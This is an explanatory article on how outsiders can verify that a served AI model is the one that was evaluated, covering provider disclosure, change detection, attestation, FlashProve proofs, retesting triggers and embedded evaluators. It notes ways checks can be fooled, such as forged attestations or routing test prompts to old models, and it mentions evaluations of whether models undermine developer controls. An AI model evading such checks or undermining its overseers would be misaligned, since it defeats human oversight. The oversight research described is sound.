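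Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change in behaviour that the provider doesn't publicly tie to a named version and date. These changes don't meet that definition, because DeepSeek listed its releases in public notes, which customers could have used to track them. But nobody outside the company can track an unannounced change to a safety filter, which can alter what users see even if the weights stay the same.

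### What providers let outsiders check

In an August 2026 paper, Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that serve their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, on 29 questions about versions, changes and safety tests. They also looked at seven hosting companies, which mostly run others' models. One person did the scoring from public documents and ordinary API access, and a co-author later audited the evidence without rescoring.

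| What the provider does | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Gives its models versioned or dated names | 9 |
| Publishes safety figures | 7 |
| Publishes safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| Documents a fixed snapshot that customers can choose | 5 |
| Allows outside benchmarking in its terms of service | 3 |
| Lists which snapshot each alias currently points to | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated | 1 |
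| Lets an outsider confirm that the served system is the evaluated one | 0 |

Most of these companies test their models, and several publish the results at length, but customers have trouble connecting the results to the product. For instance, OpenAI's GPT-5 system card reports results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers the snapshot gpt-5-2025-08-07. The date in the snapshot's name matches GPT-5's release date, so a reader can make a good guess at which tested model it corresponds to. The card doesn't confirm the match, though OpenAI could have done so in one extra line.

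Anthropic was the only provider that named the snapshot it evaluated, but Abraham and Bucknall gave it only partial credit. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic said it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot, but some of the figures for dangerous abilities were the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Using the highest score is sensible for deciding whether Opus 4.7 was safe to release because it errs on the side of caution. That score is less useful as a baseline for a later model, since nobody outside Anthropic knows which snapshot produced it.

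Chatbots are harder to trace than APIs. None of the seven companies with both kinds of product disclosed which snapshot its chatbot was running. A regulator who finds a problem in the chatbot therefore can't infer whether a business using the API has the same problem.

A score of zero here means that Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples and found no public way to check. It isn't evidence of misconduct, and the companies may keep excellent internal records. But a hospital or bank that has to justify its own use of a model can't cite records it hasn't seen.

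It may not be free to run its own checks either. Six of the nine providers had terms that banned benchmarking or restricted competitive use broadly enough to discourage it. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025 under a clause on competing products, and according to press reports, benchmarking was among Anthropic's concerns. Companies have a legitimate interest in stopping rivals from copying their models. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith testing by researchers and auditors, which would largely preserve that interest.

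### One model at several hosts

Customers can often buy the same model from more than one company, and each may run it differently. By default, Microsoft's Azure service adds content filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. A safety test on Azure could therefore give a better result than the same test on OpenAI's API, and a customer who switched from Azure to OpenAI's API would lose the filters.

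Hosts can also change a model's numerical precision. Of the seven, only Together AI disclosed the precision of each model. It serves gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, in MXFP4, the 4-bit format OpenAI released it in. Groq serves the same model without disclosing the precision. A customer would want to know the precision because some 4-bit copies of small models refuse far fewer harmful requests than the originals.

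Even a model's retirement date can vary between platforms. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. An approval valid "until the model is retired" would have had two end dates.

Abraham and Bucknall found the best answer to this problem at Replicate, another host. Replicate identifies each version by a content hash, a short code calculated from the contents of the files, which changes if anything in them changes. An evaluator can record the hash of the version it tested, and a customer can request that version months later. No other company in the sample offered an equivalent, but Replicate's system shows that providers could build one.

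A hash covers only the data it is computed from. If the packaged files include the weights and the code that runs them, the hash identifies the exact version of both. It doesn't cover a search engine that the model queries, a database that someone updates every night or a filter on another server. Customers also have to trust that Replicate is running the files that the hash identifies.

### Detecting a change from the answers

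An outsider can test for a change by asking a model the same questions at different times and comparing the answers. Because a model's answers vary by chance, one different answer isn't enough to show a change. For example, a customer might ask a model 100 times to name an animal and get "cat" 50 times, then repeat the test a month later and get "cat" 30 times. A gap that large would arise by chance in fewer than 1 in 100 such comparisons, so something has probably changed. Researchers use many different prompts in one test, which lets them detect smaller changes with fewer questions in total.

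*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) compared answers from commercial services with answers from Meta's published weights for four Llama models. Of 31 services, 11 gave a measurably different mix of answers. With about ten answers per prompt, the test typically had a 77% chance of detecting the kinds of alteration studied, such as compression or a hidden watermark, so a single test would miss many altered models. The comparison also needs the original weights, which outsiders don't have for Claude or GPT-5. For those models, they can only compare current answers with earlier ones, so they might learn that a model has changed since March without knowing whether the March version was the one the developer had evaluated.

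Some providers also return the probability that the model gave to each token, which makes changes to the model much easier to detect. Chauvin and colleagues, in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, asked for only one token per request and could detect a single step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. At that price, a customer could check every hour. But many providers don't offer these probabilities, and a provider that did not want customers to notice its updates could stop offering them.

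Very sensitive tests, however, can raise an alarm over a single step of fine-tuning, which seldom matters for safety. Moving a model to new hardware might also trigger one by shifting the probabilities slightly. A customer who reopened an approval after every alarm would soon start to ignore the alarms. It would be better to respond to an alarm by running a short set of safety questions and asking the provider what it did.

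A test that detects no change doesn't prove that nothing changed, either. A new filter for questions about weapons, for example, won't affect the response to a prompt about animals. Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that tests based on text alone struggle to detect subtle changes and providers that substitute another model only some of the time. A dishonest provider could also recognise the test prompts and send them to the old model.

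### Attestation and proofs

In hardware attestation, a suitable chip in the provider's server calculates a hash of the software it loads and signs the hash with a secret key that the chip's manufacturer built in. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the one the evaluator recorded. If the hashes match, the customer doesn't have to take the provider's word for what the server loaded.

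The slowdown from attestation is small enough for everyday use. Chrapek and colleagues (2025) found in *Confidential LLM Inference* that running models in the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 chip reduced the tokens processed per second by 4% to 8%.

Attestation's main weakness is that the provider, or its cloud company, has physical control of the machines. In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that someone could extract signing keys from protected Intel and AMD servers by attaching a device costing less than $1,000 to the memory. An attacker with such keys can forge an attestation, including for work on Nvidia chips. Few providers would do this to hide a model update, so attestation is still good protection against mistakes and quiet cost-cutting. It is less convincing where a government doesn't trust the company at all.

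Attestation has the same gap as Replicate's hash. If the server loads the model at start-up and receives the system prompt later, the signed hash may not include the prompt.

A cryptographic proof avoids relying on the chip. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that this model produced a given reply. The commitment identifies the weights without revealing them, and the proof doesn't reveal them either. An evaluator could check proofs against the commitment while testing the model and name that commitment in its report. Customers could then check proofs for their own replies against the same commitment to confirm that the replies came from the evaluated weights.

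*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the resources FlashProve needs for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. The commitment takes about 39 minutes to prepare and covers roughly 16 million requests. A proof for a 1,024-token request is almost 19 megabytes, and a customer needs about 17 seconds to check it. Producing proofs takes about 72 times as much computing as ordinary use, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested.

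No provider could afford to produce a proof for every reply, but it might for a sample. If customers demanded proofs for one reply in 1,000, chosen at random, and each proof cost 72 times as much as the reply itself, the provider's computing bill would rise by about 7%. A provider that secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of its replies would have a 95% chance of being caught within 300 checks, or about 300,000 replies. For this to work, customers would have to choose the replies after receiving them, and the slow proving run would have to reproduce the original answer exactly.

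FlashProve is not yet ready to link the model that was tested to the model in service. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic won't promise that the paper, the formally checked protocol and the running code all match. The proof also covers only the model's own computation, so a filter that blocks a question before it reaches the model would need separate evidence.

### Three triggers for disclosure and retesting

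Knowing that a system has changed doesn't settle whether its approval still holds. European and Californian rules depend largely on words such as "material" and "substantially", which leave much to the developer. Abraham and Bucknall propose three more specific triggers:

- *Capability.* A change requires a full new evaluation if it moves benchmark scores beyond a set threshold, significantly alters refusals on a fixed set of prompts, or gives the model a dangerous ability it lacked before.
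- *Drift.* A change requires updated documents if the model's answers to a large set of prompts shift beyond a set amount, for example because it follows formatting instructions less reliably.
- *Component.* A change to the system prompt, filters, databases, routing, tools, computing effort or tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) goes into a public log within a fixed time, whether or not anyone has measured an effect.

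Suppose the provider of the chatbot in the email example rewrites its system prompt. The component trigger requires the provider to log the change. The provider then runs its fixed prompts and finds that refusals of harmful requests have fallen from 96% to 88%. If the threshold were 5 percentage points, this 8-point fall would also require the provider to evaluate the system again. The provider should measure the fall from the last fully evaluated version, as Google's framework does, so that several small declines can together reach the threshold. These numbers are invented, and Abraham and Bucknall also offer their thresholds only as illustrations.

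Developers would have an incentive to tune a system to the fixed prompts. A model could keep refusing those prompts while becoming easier to misuse in other ways, and the log would show a stable score. Abraham and Bucknall accept this objection. They suggest changing the prompts regularly or giving trusted outsiders secret prompts, but expect these measures only to reduce the problem.

The component trigger is harder for a provider to tune around because it depends on what the provider changed, not on a score. It is also the cheapest of the three and seems the best place to start. A provider could still leave a change out of the log, but that would break a clear rule instead of interpreting a vague one. A detailed public entry about a filter might help attackers find its weak points, so the provider could publish only the date and the part that changed, and give the details to a regulator.

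### How a car carries its approval

Car regulators faced a similar problem once manufacturers began to update cars over the internet. In many countries, an authority must approve a type of car before the manufacturer can sell it, and a later update can change the steering or brakes that the authority examined. UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, links the approval to the software through an identification number called an RXSWIN.

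The manufacturer assigns one number for each regulation that the software affects, so the steering software has a different number from the braking software. An inspector can read the numbers through the car's diagnostic port. When an update requires the authority to extend the approval or issue a new one, the manufacturer has to change the number. The manufacturer also keeps a register of the software versions that each number covers, with data for checking that nobody has altered the software.

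The number identifies an approval rather than an exact version of the software, so it can stay the same after a small fix that doesn't affect the approval. Manufacturers therefore have no reason to put off minor repairs. AI providers, by contrast, mostly publish model names without linking them to any approval.

Car manufacturers, like AI developers, make the first judgement about whether an update affects the approval. But an authority must already have certified the manufacturer's process for managing updates, and the certificate lasts up to three years. The authority can also use the register to review how the manufacturer judged earlier updates. OpenAI and Google decide which changes to their models are material without any such certificate.

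An AI provider could return an approval number with every answer. The payroll company's software would compare it with the number in the company's own statement and stop the agent if the two numbers differed. The company would need a second number for the parts it controls, such as the scaffold and the tools, because the provider can't vouch for those.

The comparison with cars fails in one respect, because an inspector can examine a car and the software in it, while a hosted model stays on the provider's servers. An approval number for a hosted model would be only the provider's claim unless attestation or an outside inspector backed it up.

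### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), leading AI companies had committed to giving such evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. An evaluator who could see deployment records could compare the model in service with the tested one.

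Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced employee-like access for a team from METR. The team's six members work on company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto METR's conclusions. EconoTimes also quotes Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, as saying that repeatable tests matter alongside access. Evaluators can repeat a test properly only if they know which model snapshot they used the first time.

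METR may be able to use its access to follow a Claude model after release, but it has not yet published on whether customers are getting the model that Anthropic evaluated. Its November report on Anthropic measured how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company as saying that the first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use". METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

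Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models try to undermine their developer's controls during training, evaluation and use inside the company.

The fourth assessor, Transluce, comes closest to examining the models customers use, because its agreement lets it publish results only about released models. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of how good OpenAI's alignment tests are, not a check on the models the company serves. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December, so it would be over before any change OpenAI made to a model in February. OpenAI decides on any request for more access. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

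Mowshowitz, the blogger known as thezvi, welcomes the pilots but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to that. For linking a tested model to a served one, the length of the access matters more than its depth, because six weeks of deep access would reveal little about an update in the seventh.

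It makes sense for evaluators to start with training because a model can do serious harm before any customer uses it, and their time is limited. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version just before release could not have caught problems like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development.

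Checking released models would take little of that time. Once a week, an evaluator could compare hashes of the weights, system prompts and filters in service with those from the last full evaluation, and publish whether they matched. The result would reveal almost nothing useful to a competitor, so the company would have little reason to redact it. The evaluator should also check a few servers directly, because the company's records could be wrong.
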